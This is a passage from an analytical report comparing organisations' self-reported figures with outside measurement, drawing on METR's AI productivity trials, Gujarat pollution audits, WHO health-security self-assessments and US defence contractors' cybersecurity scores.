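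The measured times were also self-reported, because the developers wrote them down after each task. The same people therefore logged their times accurately enough to reveal a slowdown, yet reported a speedup when they summarised their experience. Becker and colleagues had screen recordings for checking some of the logs, and in a separate analysis of how developers spent their time, they excluded tasks where the two differed by more than 20%. The logs were not perfect, but if the developers' faith in AI had biased them, it would have shortened the recorded times with AI and hidden the slowdown. A questionnaire can make use of this difference between logging and summarising. A company can answer "How many accounts can read the weights?" by counting, but to answer "How far has your access policy reduced the risk of theft?" it has to imagine not having the policy.

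The experts' forecasts were further off than the developers', although the researchers had given the experts detailed information about the study and paid them more for accurate answers. The experts were independent and well informed, but they had not measured anything. An outside assessment in which experts read documents and give an opinion could fail in the same way.

The trial covered only 16 people. They worked on projects that averaged over a million lines of code and that they already knew so well that AI could add little to their knowledge. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed, including this familiarity, the size of the projects and over-optimism about AI. They warned against extending the result to other settings or later tools. Developers who use today's AI may well be faster, but the trial is still evidence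 about how well people estimate an effect they cannot observe.

To update the figure, the same organisation began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR nevertheless called the data an unreliable signal, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

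A task like that would have shown a 90% saving, and its absence made AI look less useful than it was. In Rubin's terms, such tasks were missing not at random. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. The time logs also became less reliable, because people who ran AI agents in the background while working on something else found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, and that its new estimates are too low, but it cannot tell by how much.

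In the first trial the developers' own estimates were too favourable to AI, and in the second the measurement was probably not favourable enough. When a self-estimate and an outside measurement disagree, the measurement can also be wrong, so anyone comparing them needs to check which cases the outsider did not see.

METR also continued to collect self-estimates, as AI companies do when they survey their staff about what AI adds to their work. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the wording, between 1.4 and 2 times for value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions.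 It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the first trial and had corrected their answers accordingly, although they may have overcorrected or had different work to do. If the first explanation is right, telling respondents how wrong earlier self-estimates were could improve later ones. Checking respondents' answers for consistency is less useful. METR asked about value in several ways and got moderately consistent replies, but acknowledged that it had little means of testing whether the respondents' perceptions were accurate.

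### Auditors whom polluters hired

If organisations can't or won't measure themselves accurately, a sender might require them to use an outside auditor. In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which would visit three times a year to measure air and water pollution. An auditor could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for filing false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

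By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the audits were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system and left the other 240 under the existing one.

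| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | By the researchers, at random |
| Payment | From the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | From a central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on readings | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20%, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

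To check the existing system's accuracy, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants that had stayed in it. These back-checks showed that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while 59% were over it in the back-checks. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

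The auditors also failed to identify some very clean plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a figure just inside the limit cost an auditor less than measuring and documenting a very low one. A full audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants paid far less on average, so many auditors had presumably not taken all the readings. In those cases, perhaps nobody at the plant or the audit firm knew the true figure. This would still count as withholding under the definitions used for questionnaires, because they could have found out, even though they had no known figure to hide.

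Under the new system, the rate of false compliance reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, although some readings still bunched just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. These firms had the same expertise in both places, so auditors' skill cannot explain either the false reports or the improvement.

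Lack of money might account for some of them, since a firm that worked under both systems was paid enough to cover the measurements at one plant and often not at another. The experiment cannot settle this because the researchers introduced the changes together. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that some would not have worked alone. An auditor whom nobody checked could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings. If plants did the hiring, even an auditor who faced checks would still have gained from a reputation for leniency.

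Some evidence hints at the effects of separate parts of the package. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. Because this compares two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump. Auditors in the old system also became more accurate after a recent back-check at one of their plants, which Duflo and colleagues present as tentative evidence that checks matter. Copying only part of the package, such as checking the work of evaluators whom AI companies still choose themselves, may not deliver the same 80% reduction.

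The more accurate audits led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme half per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

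The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The reductions came from the worst polluters, many of which remained over the limit. These plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report. The regulator seldom shut down or disconnected a plant slightly over the limit, but it did so, or threatened to, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. Asking the plants only whether they complied would have missed nearly all of the improvement, even if every plant had answered truthfully.

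The new system did not lead more plants to file audits. Each year, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed none, although they risked closure. Some disputed that the rules applied to them, and others had closed or changed their products. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were the ones that did not file. Better auditors could not correct for this, and the researchers could see it only because they surveyed all the plants.

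The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they describe these figures as far from definitive. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a summary of the work by Duflo and colleagues. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the effects might weaken if the colleges that did the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

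## Countries' own health-security scores compared with outside evaluation

Epidemic preparedness allows an unusually direct comparison between self-reports and outside evaluations. Governments score their own readiness every year, and since 2016 teams of visiting experts have scored many of the same governments on much the same points.

### The duty to report

The International Health Regulations (IHR) bind 196 states to act together against diseases that cross borders. The version adopted in 2005 came into force in June 2007. Articles 5 and 13, reproduced in the World Health Organization (WHO)'s *International Health Regulations (2005) Monitoring and Evaluation Framework* (2018), require each state to build, within five years, the capacity to detect, assess, report and respond to outbreaks. Article 54 also requires states to report their progress to the World Health Assembly, the meeting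 of WHO's member governments.

From 2010 to 2017, WHO collected these reports with a 256-question questionnaire sent to each government's national focal point, the office that deals with WHO about the Regulations. *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour, 2019) compares this questionnaire with its shorter successor. One question in the 2013 edition, WHO's *IHR Core Capacity Monitoring Framework* (2013), was whether at least 80% of reporting units sent in their disease data on time. Officials could answer "Yes", "No" or "Not Known". A "Yes" meant that the function existed and was of adequate quality, and officials were supposed to answer "No" if their country had only part of it. Governments did not have to send evidence.

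WHO counted every "Not Known" as a "No", which penalised officials for admitting that they did not know. Suppose a government has 60% of the listed functions, but its officials know the answer to only half of the questions. If they correctly answer "yes" to 60% of that half and mark the rest "Not Known", the government scores 30%. If they instead guess "yes" on 80% of the rest, it scores 70%. Not knowing the answer therefore inflated a score only when officials answered "yes" anyway.

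In 2018 WHO replaced the questionnaire with the States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Reporting tool, or SPAR. The first edition had 24 indicators, grouped under 13 capacities such as laboratories and food safety. For each indicator, officials choose one of five levels, and each level lists conditions the country must meet. A second edition in 2021 raised the number of indicators to 35.

The outside assessment is the Joint External Evaluation, which WHO introduced in 2016 after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. A government volunteers for an evaluation and first assesses itself, then experts led by WHO visit for a week, discuss the evidence with officials and score the country from 1 to 5 on each indicator (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*). The experts start from the government's own account, so the evaluation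 is not fully independent of self-assessment. The intended interval between evaluations is four to five years, and few rich countries have volunteered.

### From patchy to near-complete reporting

WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015), the report of a review committee, states that 42 of 193 states had declared that they met the requirements by the original deadline of June 2012. WHO gave 118 others two more years. By November 2014, 64 states said they met the minimum standards, 81 had asked for a further extension and 48 had not told WHO their intentions. If those 48 had answered, the share of states claiming to comply would have been between 33% (if none of them claimed to) and 58% (if all of them did). The committee thought the silent group was probably mixed and that some of its members might have met the standards. It also complained of the "variable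 quality and reliability" of the self-assessments WHO did receive.

The number of self-assessments for 2014 is less certain than later counts. Tsai and Turbat (2020), in *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations*, give a figure of only 60 without citing a source. That is hard to reconcile with the average of 70% of states a year, or about 137, that Kandel and colleagues report. Either the number was exceptionally low in 2014 or the 60 refers to something narrower.

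| Year | States with a self-assessment | Share of 196 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 60 (doubtful) | 31% |
| 2016 | 127 | 65% |
| 2017 | 163 | 83% |
| 2018 | 190 | 97% |
| 2021 | 184 | 94% |
| 2025 | 195 | 99% |

The jump in reporting in 2018 came with a shorter form and more help from WHO. Staff held online and face-to-face meetings, ran regional training sessions and followed up with the focal points, according to WHO's *IHR States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Reporting 2019* (2019). Countries can't build new record systems in a year, so much of the earlier failure to report was probably due to low priority or the burden of the form. The countries that didn't report weren't all poor. Ireland, Guinea and Iraq all filed nothing for 2016, according to WHO's list of submissions, *IHR States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Reporting*.

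WHO's *Health Emergency Preparedness* (2026) gives the latest figure of 195 states reporting their own scores in 2025. Almost every state now reports, but WHO supported only 20 outside evaluations that year. In any given year, nobody outside the government has recently checked most countries' scores.

### The size of the gap

The first comparisons found that governments scored themselves much higher than outside evaluators did. *Measuring Global Health Security* (Tsai and Katz, 2018) compared the two scores for 32 countries that had both for the same year. The outside scores were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower on a five-point scale.

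The old questionnaire's rules make this gap more striking. A country with half a laboratory network was supposed to answer "no", whereas the evaluators could give it a middling level. Strict answers should therefore have produced self-scores below the outside scores. Officials seem to have answered "yes" for functions that existed in some form, much as the Slovenian firms filled in a familiar survey without reading its instructions.

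Kandel and colleagues found a similar gap for 2017 and almost none for 2018, the first year of the new form. In 2017 governments gave themselves 75% on average and the evaluators gave them 56%. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.59. It would have been a perfect 1 if every government had overstated its capacity by the same 19 points, so some must have overstated it much more than others, and subtracting 19 points from every score would not have corrected the errors. In 2018 the averages were 53.2% and 52.6%, with a correlation of 0.87.

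Larger comparisons have not found that near-perfect agreement. Stone, Weg and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of Alignment Between WHO Joint External Evaluation and State Party Self-Assessment Scores*, used data from 2018 and 2019 to test whether the American defence department could rely on the scores when planning aid. They tried three ways of converting one scale into the other, but the scores did not align under any of them, partly because the two tools defined many capacities differently.

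The largest and newest comparison, *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026), matched 108 evaluations in 93 countries with self-assessments from the same year. It compared only indicators that covered the same concept, which left 1,445 pairs of scores.

| Comparison | Period | Evaluations | Self-score minus outside score, out of 100 |
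|---|---|---|---|
| Kandel and colleagues | 2017 | Not given | 18 |
| Kandel and colleagues | 2018 | Not given | 0.5 |
| Bishowkarma and colleagues | 2016–17 | 52 | 20 |
| Bishowkarma and colleagues | 2018–20 | 31 | 8 |
| Bishowkarma and colleagues | 2022–23 | 22 | 6 |

Both studies found that the gap shrank a great deal around 2018, but they differ on whether it vanished. The second is more convincing because it covers more years. Bishowkarma and colleagues attribute the difference to the data after 2018. In the latest period, 25 of the 28 matched indicators showed no statistically significant difference. But with only 22 evaluations, a moderate difference on a single indicator could easily go undetected, and the governments' own scores were still 6 points higher on average across all the indicators.

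Everyone who wrote the two studies worked for WHO, which designed the form and runs the evaluations, so they had an interest in finding that the new form worked. Kandel and Chungong also contributed to the later study, which reached a less favorable result than their earlier one.

### Why the scores converged

In Kandel and colleagues' comparison, the average outside score fell by about 3 points between 2017 and 2018, while the average self-score fell by 22. Different countries volunteered each year, which may explain some of that drop. Kandel and colleagues offer four explanations for the rest: the new form had clearer conditions, it was simpler, countries had learned from being evaluated and had begun consulting across ministries, and other reviews gave them more information.

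Clearer conditions are the best-supported explanation for the closer scores. The new form uses the same kind of five-level scale as the evaluators, which would bring the scores closer even if officials knew no more than before. One early indicator combined infection control with the prevention of infections caught in hospital, and governments scored themselves more than 20 points higher on it than the evaluators did. Agreement improved after WHO split the indicator in two, although Bishowkarma and colleagues still found significant gaps on both subjects in 2022–23.

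The number of questions probably mattered less. After WHO raised the number of indicators from 24 to 35 in 2021, the gap widened slightly at first, but only three countries had an evaluation between January 2021 and June 2022. By 2022–23 the gap was smaller than it had been with 24 indicators. This is only a weak test, because 35 indicators is still far fewer than 256 questions.

Being evaluated, or expecting to be, seems to have lowered countries' self-scores somewhat even before the new form existed. Tsai and Turbat found that average self-scores fell by 2 to 8 points on all 13 parts of the old questionnaire between 2016 and 2017. They suggest that governments had learned the evaluators' standards, or had become more careful because experts might come and check. The fall in scores therefore doesn't show whether governments had earlier been unable to score themselves accurately or had exaggerated.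 Tsai and Turbat also mention lost funding, which could have lowered real capacity.

Consultation would help where one official lacks facts that colleagues in other ministries have. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes how officials responsible for human health, animal health, the environment and national security in Sierra Leone meet for two or three days each year to agree on the scores. Each group must give the evidence for its score, which the whole meeting then discusses. WHO could test how much consultation matters, because its *International Health Regulations (2005) State Party self-assessment annual reporting tool* (2018) records whether one official or several sectors completed the form. If consultation reduces error, the gap between self-reported scores and outside evaluations should be smaller for countries where several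 sectors completed it. None of the published comparisons reports this.

The Sierra Leone workshop also shows how agreement could arise without better knowledge. The same people fill in the annual form and a practice version of the outside evaluation at the same meeting. A government could likewise copy its scores from an outside evaluation onto its own form later that year. Kandel and colleagues come close to saying this when they say the other reviews provide "additional information" for self-assessment. Wholesale copying is unlikely because it would have pushed the correlation nearer to 1 and left no 8-point gap in 2018–20, but partial copying is quite possible. Researchers could check by comparing countries that submitted their form before the evaluators' visit with those that submitted it afterwards.

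If a country copied its self-score from an outside evaluation, the score would be about as accurate as that evaluation, but countries that had never been evaluated would have nothing to copy. They may also be less candid than the countries in these comparisons, which had all invited outsiders to look for their weaknesses. The 6-point gap is therefore an estimate for countries that volunteered for evaluation, and the gap among the rest could be larger.

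The third indicator with a significant difference in 2022–23 concerned the work of the national focal point, the office that coordinates the self-assessment. Its staff should know more about their own work than about anything else on the form, which weakens the case that the remaining gap comes from respondents not knowing the answer. This is only weak evidence, because with 28 indicators, one or two significant differences would be likely by chance alone.

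### Larger gaps in more developed countries

Tsai and Turbat found that poorer countries tended to have smaller gaps between their self-scores and outside evaluations. If governments overstated their readiness only because they lacked records and skilled staff, the gap should be widest in the poorest countries. Tsai and Turbat divided 74 countries with published evaluations into those with an above-average gap and those with a smaller one. They then looked at each country's rating on the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, and its civil liberties rating from Freedom House, an American organisation.

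More developed countries had 3.18 times the odds of a large gap (confidence interval 1.71 to 5.93). Odds differ from probability, so if 30% of less developed countries had a large gap, this ratio would imply that about 58% of more developed countries did.

Tsai and Turbat found that civil liberties had no significant effect on the gap after controlling for development. They had expected freer countries to have smaller gaps, because journalists and citizens can expose an inflated score. Large gaps were more common among both the freest and the least free countries. Tsai and Turbat suggest that free, wealthy countries have many specialists, who may have disagreed with the visiting evaluators about what a new and loosely defined indicator required. Poor countries knew that they lacked basic capacities, so their own scores and the evaluators' scores were both low. Tsai and Turbat are more suspicious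 of some countries with few civil liberties, which kept giving themselves 100 on more than 80% of items although their development and health workforce had been poor for years.

The way the scores were converted may explain part of the pattern. Tsai and Turbat divided the self-reported percentages by 20 to get a scale from 0 to 5, but the evaluators' scale starts at 1. Suppose two countries report honestly, the evaluators agree with them, and the evaluators' scores rise evenly with capacity. A country with 20% of the required capacity would score itself 1.0 and get 1.8 from the evaluators, while one with 80% would score itself 4.0 and get 4.2. Subtracting the evaluators' score from the self-score gives a result 0.6 points higher for the stronger country, though neither has exaggerated. Since the average gap was only 1 to 1.5 points, this could have moved quite a few developed countries into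 the large-gap group.

The newer data show a different pattern. Bishowkarma and colleagues found an average gap of 11 points in both high-income and low-income countries, and 15 to 17 points in middle-income countries. Most evaluations of high-income countries took place in 2016–17, when gaps were largest everywhere, so timing cannot explain their small gap.

Neither study found the widest gaps in the poorest countries, which counts against inability as the whole explanation but does not rule it out as part of one. A health ministry needs no records to know that the country has no reference laboratory, but if half the provinces have laboratories, somebody has to find out which of them work. Bishowkarma and colleagues did find the least agreement where average scores fell between 40 and 80. They suggest that the descriptions of the middle levels may be too vague, and that scores near either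 end of a scale have less room to differ.

Outside evaluators can also be wrong. Bishowkarma and colleagues write that no gold standard exists for these capacities and that outside scores depend on who is on the team. Evaluators tend to apply global standards and look for proof that a system works, whereas officials may be satisfied that it exists. Because of this difference, a government with complete records and no wish to mislead anyone could still score itself a level higher than the evaluators do.

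### Self-scores and the COVID-19 pandemic

Satria and Tsai (2025), in *Why do International Health Regulations self-assessment capacities (SPAR) scores not predict COVID-19*, compared the 2021 self-scores of 80 countries with a COVID-19 resilience score from 0 to 12. The resilience score gave equal weight to the state of the epidemic, how far the country had reopened, and quality of life. After adjusting for civil liberties and government effectiveness, they found that a self-score ten points higher was associated with a resilience score 0.3 to 0.4 points higher. This association came from the quality-of-life component, and self-scores had no significant relationship with the state of the epidemic or with reopening.

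Satria and Tsai conclude that the form neglects the social side of preparedness, such as agreeing in advance how to balance disease control against people's freedom and livelihoods. Their data only weakly support this conclusion. They measured quality of life by happiness, peacefulness, economic growth and human development, most of which reflect long-standing prosperity. They did not adjust for income, although 62% of countries with high self-scores were high-income, compared with 16% of those with low self-scores. Their epidemic measures also relied on reported cases, deaths and tests, so a country that detected more infections could look worse than one that missed them. *Learning from COVID-19*, a systematic review, found that countries with higher self-scores had fewer cases and deaths in some studies, but that high scores often did not lead to effective management of the pandemic.

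Bishowkarma and colleagues note that studies found no clear association between COVID-19 outcomes and either countries' own scores or those from outside evaluations. Because the outside scores did not predict outcomes any better, the self-reported scores' failure to predict them is not evidence that countries reported inaccurately. A government can truthfully report that it has laboratories and an emergency plan, and visiting experts can confirm this, without either knowing whether ministers will follow the plan. Satria and Tsai propose a new indicator, which would also be self-scored, for whether governments discuss such choices with the public before a crisis.

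## Defence contractors' own cybersecurity scores compared with government assessment

Companies that sell to the American military have more money to gain by overrating themselves than health ministries do, because since late 2020 they have needed a cybersecurity score on file to win many contracts, and most of them worked out the score themselves. The Defense Department relies on about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress. Many hold "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but which they must protect by law. These companies must meet 110 security requirements written by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

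### How the score works

The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) starts every contractor at 110 points and deducts points for each requirement it has not met. The deduction is 5 points if the gap could let an attacker exploit the network or steal a lot of information (42 requirements), 3 if the damage would be confined (14), and 1 if the effect would be limited or indirect (51). Two more requirements, on login and encryption, carry a deduction of 3 or 5 depending on how much the contractor has in place. The last requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because a contractor without one cannot be assessed and gets no score. A contractor that has a plan but meets no other requirement loses 313 points and scores −203.

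Take a small company with four gaps:

| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Remote users and administrators need a second proof of identity to log in, but ordinary staff do not | 3 |
| The company encrypts its files with software that has not passed the federal validation tests | 3 |
| Nobody scans the network for vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Nobody gets an alert when the logging system fails | 1 |
| **Score** | **110 − 12 = 98** |

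If the company also has no plan of action for closing these gaps, it loses another 3 points and scores 95.

An honest IT manager could easily give this company 104. The manager knows that staff use login codes and that the files are encrypted, but may not know that the encryption software itself must be validated, even if it uses an approved algorithm. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022) lists the ten requirements that contractors most often failed when the department's own assessors checked. Contractors failed the requirement for validated encryption most often, followed by the one for multifactor login.

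Apart from those two requirements, the method gives no credit for unfinished work. A contractor three quarters of the way through every requirement would score close to −203, though its staff might reasonably feel they were nearly finished. WHO's old questionnaire had a similar rule, which many health officials seem to have ignored.

The department recognises three depths of assessment and attaches a level of confidence to each.

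| Assessment | Who does it | What they examine | Confidence in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The contractor | Its own security plan | Low |
| Medium | Trained department staff | Whether the plan describes an adequate way of meeting each requirement | Medium |
| High | Trained department staff | Evidence that the safeguards work, such as scan results and demonstrations | High |

Every self-score gets the "Low" label simply because the contractor produced it, so a company that tested all its systems gets the same label as one that guessed. Officials who look up a contractor see the total but not which requirements it failed, so implausible claims are hard to spot. The label comes from the 2020 system, but the department has since deleted the contract clause behind stand-alone Basic assessments and now handles self-assessment through its certification programme, as JD Supra's *DoD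 Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* explains.

### What official assessors found

The department does not appear to have published data that pair contractors' self-scores with its own assessments. The closest available figures are averages from 2022, reported second-hand by The Net Effect (2022), a consultancy. It reported that contractors who went through a Medium assessment had given themselves an average score of 56, while the government's assessors gave them −58. The gap of 114 points is 36% of the length of the scale, compared with 20% in the earliest and widest comparison of health-security scores.

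The Net Effect concluded that many contractors do not understand how to assess themselves. That may be right, but misreading a few technical requirements cannot explain such a low average. A contractor that failed all ten requirements on Henderson and Spence's list would lose at most 36 points, whereas an average score of −58 means that assessors deducted 168 points on average. Contractors may never have worked through the requirements, or may have claimed safeguards they knew they lacked. Their security may also have been better than their paperwork showed, since a Medium assessment checks the written plan and not the network. The averages are consistent with any mixture of these three explanations. They are also hard to interpret without knowing how many contractors the department assessed and how it chose them, and the published figures include neither.

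The Net Effect also mentions a company that cut its own score from 110 to −203. The second score is hardly more believable than the first, because taken literally it means that the company did not limit who could enter its premises or log in to its computers. Perhaps the company decided to claim only what it could document.

Some self-scores are probably too low. Etactics' *CyberAB September Town Hall*, a write-up of an industry meeting, notes that contractors who close their gaps often do not update their scores. A score could stay on file for three years, so a company that improved in that time would look worse than it was.

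### Two settlements

The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. The Justice Department has used it against contractors who billed for work without following the cybersecurity rules that applied to it.

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, scored its own cybersecurity at 110, the maximum, in October 2021. Government assessors gave it −170 in February 2024, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor, Signals Increased FCA Scrutiny*. The company agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to settle False Claims Act allegations. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* states that the claims are allegations only and that there has been no determination of liability.

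A score of −170 means the assessors deducted 280 of a possible 313 points. LOGZONE met requirements worth at most 33 points, so it failed at least 76 of the 109 that carry points. Some safeguards could have lapsed in the more than two years between the two scores, but the government alleged that important ones had been missing since May 2021, before the company reported its 110. A contractor can be honestly wrong about whether its encryption is validated, but it seems unlikely to be honestly wrong about 76 requirements unless nobody had checked them.

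The other case shows how an error can turn into withholding. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct the government's record until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle this and other allegations about its security. The company may have believed its original score was correct until the consultant's report, but it then left that score in place for 11 months.

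In both cases the government alleged that the contractor knew it was breaking the rules, so they are better evidence of misreporting than of inability. However, the Act's definition of knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a contractor that entered 110 without checking could be liable even if nobody there knew the real score. MORSECORP's position got worse when it received an accurate assessment and did nothing, and a contractor with doubts might conclude that it is safer not to hire a consultant. The Act removes some of that advantage, because deliberately avoiding the answer is no defence. Some laws now penalise false statements by AI developers too, and what counts as knowing will matter just as much there.

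Neither settlement shows how common inflated scores are. If investigators pursue only contractors whose scores were wrong by 200 points or more, every case will involve a large error, whether such contractors make up 1% of the industry or 30%. The number of cases doesn't show how common they are either, because it depends on how many contractors the government assesses and how many employees come forward. The Department of Defense has counted about 39,000 companies a year that win contracts containing the main cybersecurity clause, and that count leaves out many subcontractors.

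### Higher scores and less confidence in them

*US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 302 contractors, whose average self-score had risen to +51 from +33 a year earlier. The share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. Merrill Research carried out the survey for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defence contractors and gains customers when they doubt their own scores or the government insists on proof.

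The fall in confidence is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the 65% is about 5 percentage points with 302 respondents. But the mix of companies may have changed between surveys, and respondents were describing scores that they or their colleagues had produced.

When the survey took place, contractors expected outside assessments to become compulsory in November. Those who were preparing would have read the requirements more closely and perhaps hired someone to look for gaps, which could easily have made them less confident in their old scores. Scores rose by 18 points, although this closer scrutiny should have lowered them, as happened when governments learned the standards that visiting health experts applied. Security may have improved by more than enough to offset any corrections. Or some contractors may have entered the score they thought they would soon need, and admitted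 to the interviewer that they were unsure of it. The survey cannot separate these explanations because nobody checked the respondents' systems.

Contractors do admit to failings in surveys. An average score of 51 means 59 lost points, or at least 12 unmet requirements, and contractors were supposed to have met all 110 by the end of 2017. MeriTalk reported that only 1% of respondents said they were completely ready for certification, and 32% said they were at least 80% ready. In CyberSheath's surveys before 2025, the average score was always negative, whereas the self-scores behind the government's 2022 comparison averaged 56. The two groups of companies may have been different, or contractors may be franker with a survey firm than with their biggest customer, as one would expect if they knew their official scores were too high.

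### Replacing self-scores with certificates

In 2019 the Defense Department's Inspector General found that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements. Congress then ordered the department to create a common framework, which became the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The department launched it in 2020, simplified it after companies complained about the cost, and finalized the revised version in October 2024.

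The programme has three levels. Contractors with the least sensitive information check themselves against 15 requirements every year. Those with controlled unclassified information must meet all 110 requirements and, depending on the information, either assess themselves or hire an accredited assessor every three years. For the most critical programmes, government staff assess the contractor against 24 further requirements. Between assessments, certified companies affirm each year that they still comply, so the government would again be relying on self-attestation for two years out of three.

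The first phase, which began on 10 November 2025, mainly required self-assessments. Outside assessments were to follow a year later. Contractors would choose and pay the firms that assessed them. Under the same arrangement, auditors in Gujarat had reported polluting factories as clean.

The programme also had to ensure that its assessors were competent. A private body called the Cyber AB authorises assessor firms under an unpaid contract with the department. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) examined how the Cyber AB had authorised 11 firms. Each firm had to meet 12 requirements, and the audit found that officials had made sure the firms met ten of them. The Cyber AB had authorised two firms without keeping a signed agreement and code of conduct, and four without checking that the quality control lead was certified. For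 all 11, it had not adequately verified that the firm had both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead.

The Inspector General blamed the department's chief information officer, who had no process for checking the Cyber AB's work. The audit found that the department could not be sure the firms were qualified, the same difficulty it had with contractors. It did not find that the firms were incompetent or had passed contractors who should have failed. Officials partly agreed with the ten recommendations, and five remained unresolved when the report came out.

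GAO examined the programme's planning in March 2026 and found that the department had covered six of the seven elements of a full strategy. It had not fully addressed events outside its control, above all the risk of having too few assessors. By December 2025 there were 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 were qualified to lead an assessment. If 39,000 contractors each needed an assessment every three years, there would be 13,000 assessments a year, or about 45 for each lead assessor. Demand could be lower because some contractors may assess themselves, or higher once subcontractors are counted. Department officials told GAO that leaders could issue waivers if problems arose. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose, and the department accepted its recommendation to plan for risks outside its control.

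### The suspension and the argument about cost

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly, in a memorandum quoted by the lawyers Ramish and Prince in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (2026). Government research had suggested that the rules would drive many businesses out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* reports that the timing surprised the industry, but that companies had complained about the cost for years.

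The 110 requirements still apply. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) allows contracting officers to ask for self-assessments but requires them to remove the suspended certification requirements from new and existing contracts. The department can still send its own assessors. Ramish and Prince argue that the suspension may increase contractors' risk of False Claims Act cases.

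The case for self-assessment rests mostly on small companies, which make up about two thirds of those that win contracts with the cybersecurity clause. The Small Business Administration estimated that compliance costs a small business $593,800 per certification if it needs an outside assessment and $388,600 if it can assess itself, MeriTalk reported. The difference is $205,200, or $68,400 for each year that a certificate lasts. A machine shop with one modest military contract could sensibly give it up, and the military would lose a supplier while protecting its information no better than if it had refused to share it. An outside assessment also describes a company's security only on the day of the visit, and Davies has criticised the programme for this. A careful company that reviews its own systems every month may know more about them than an assessor who comes every three years.

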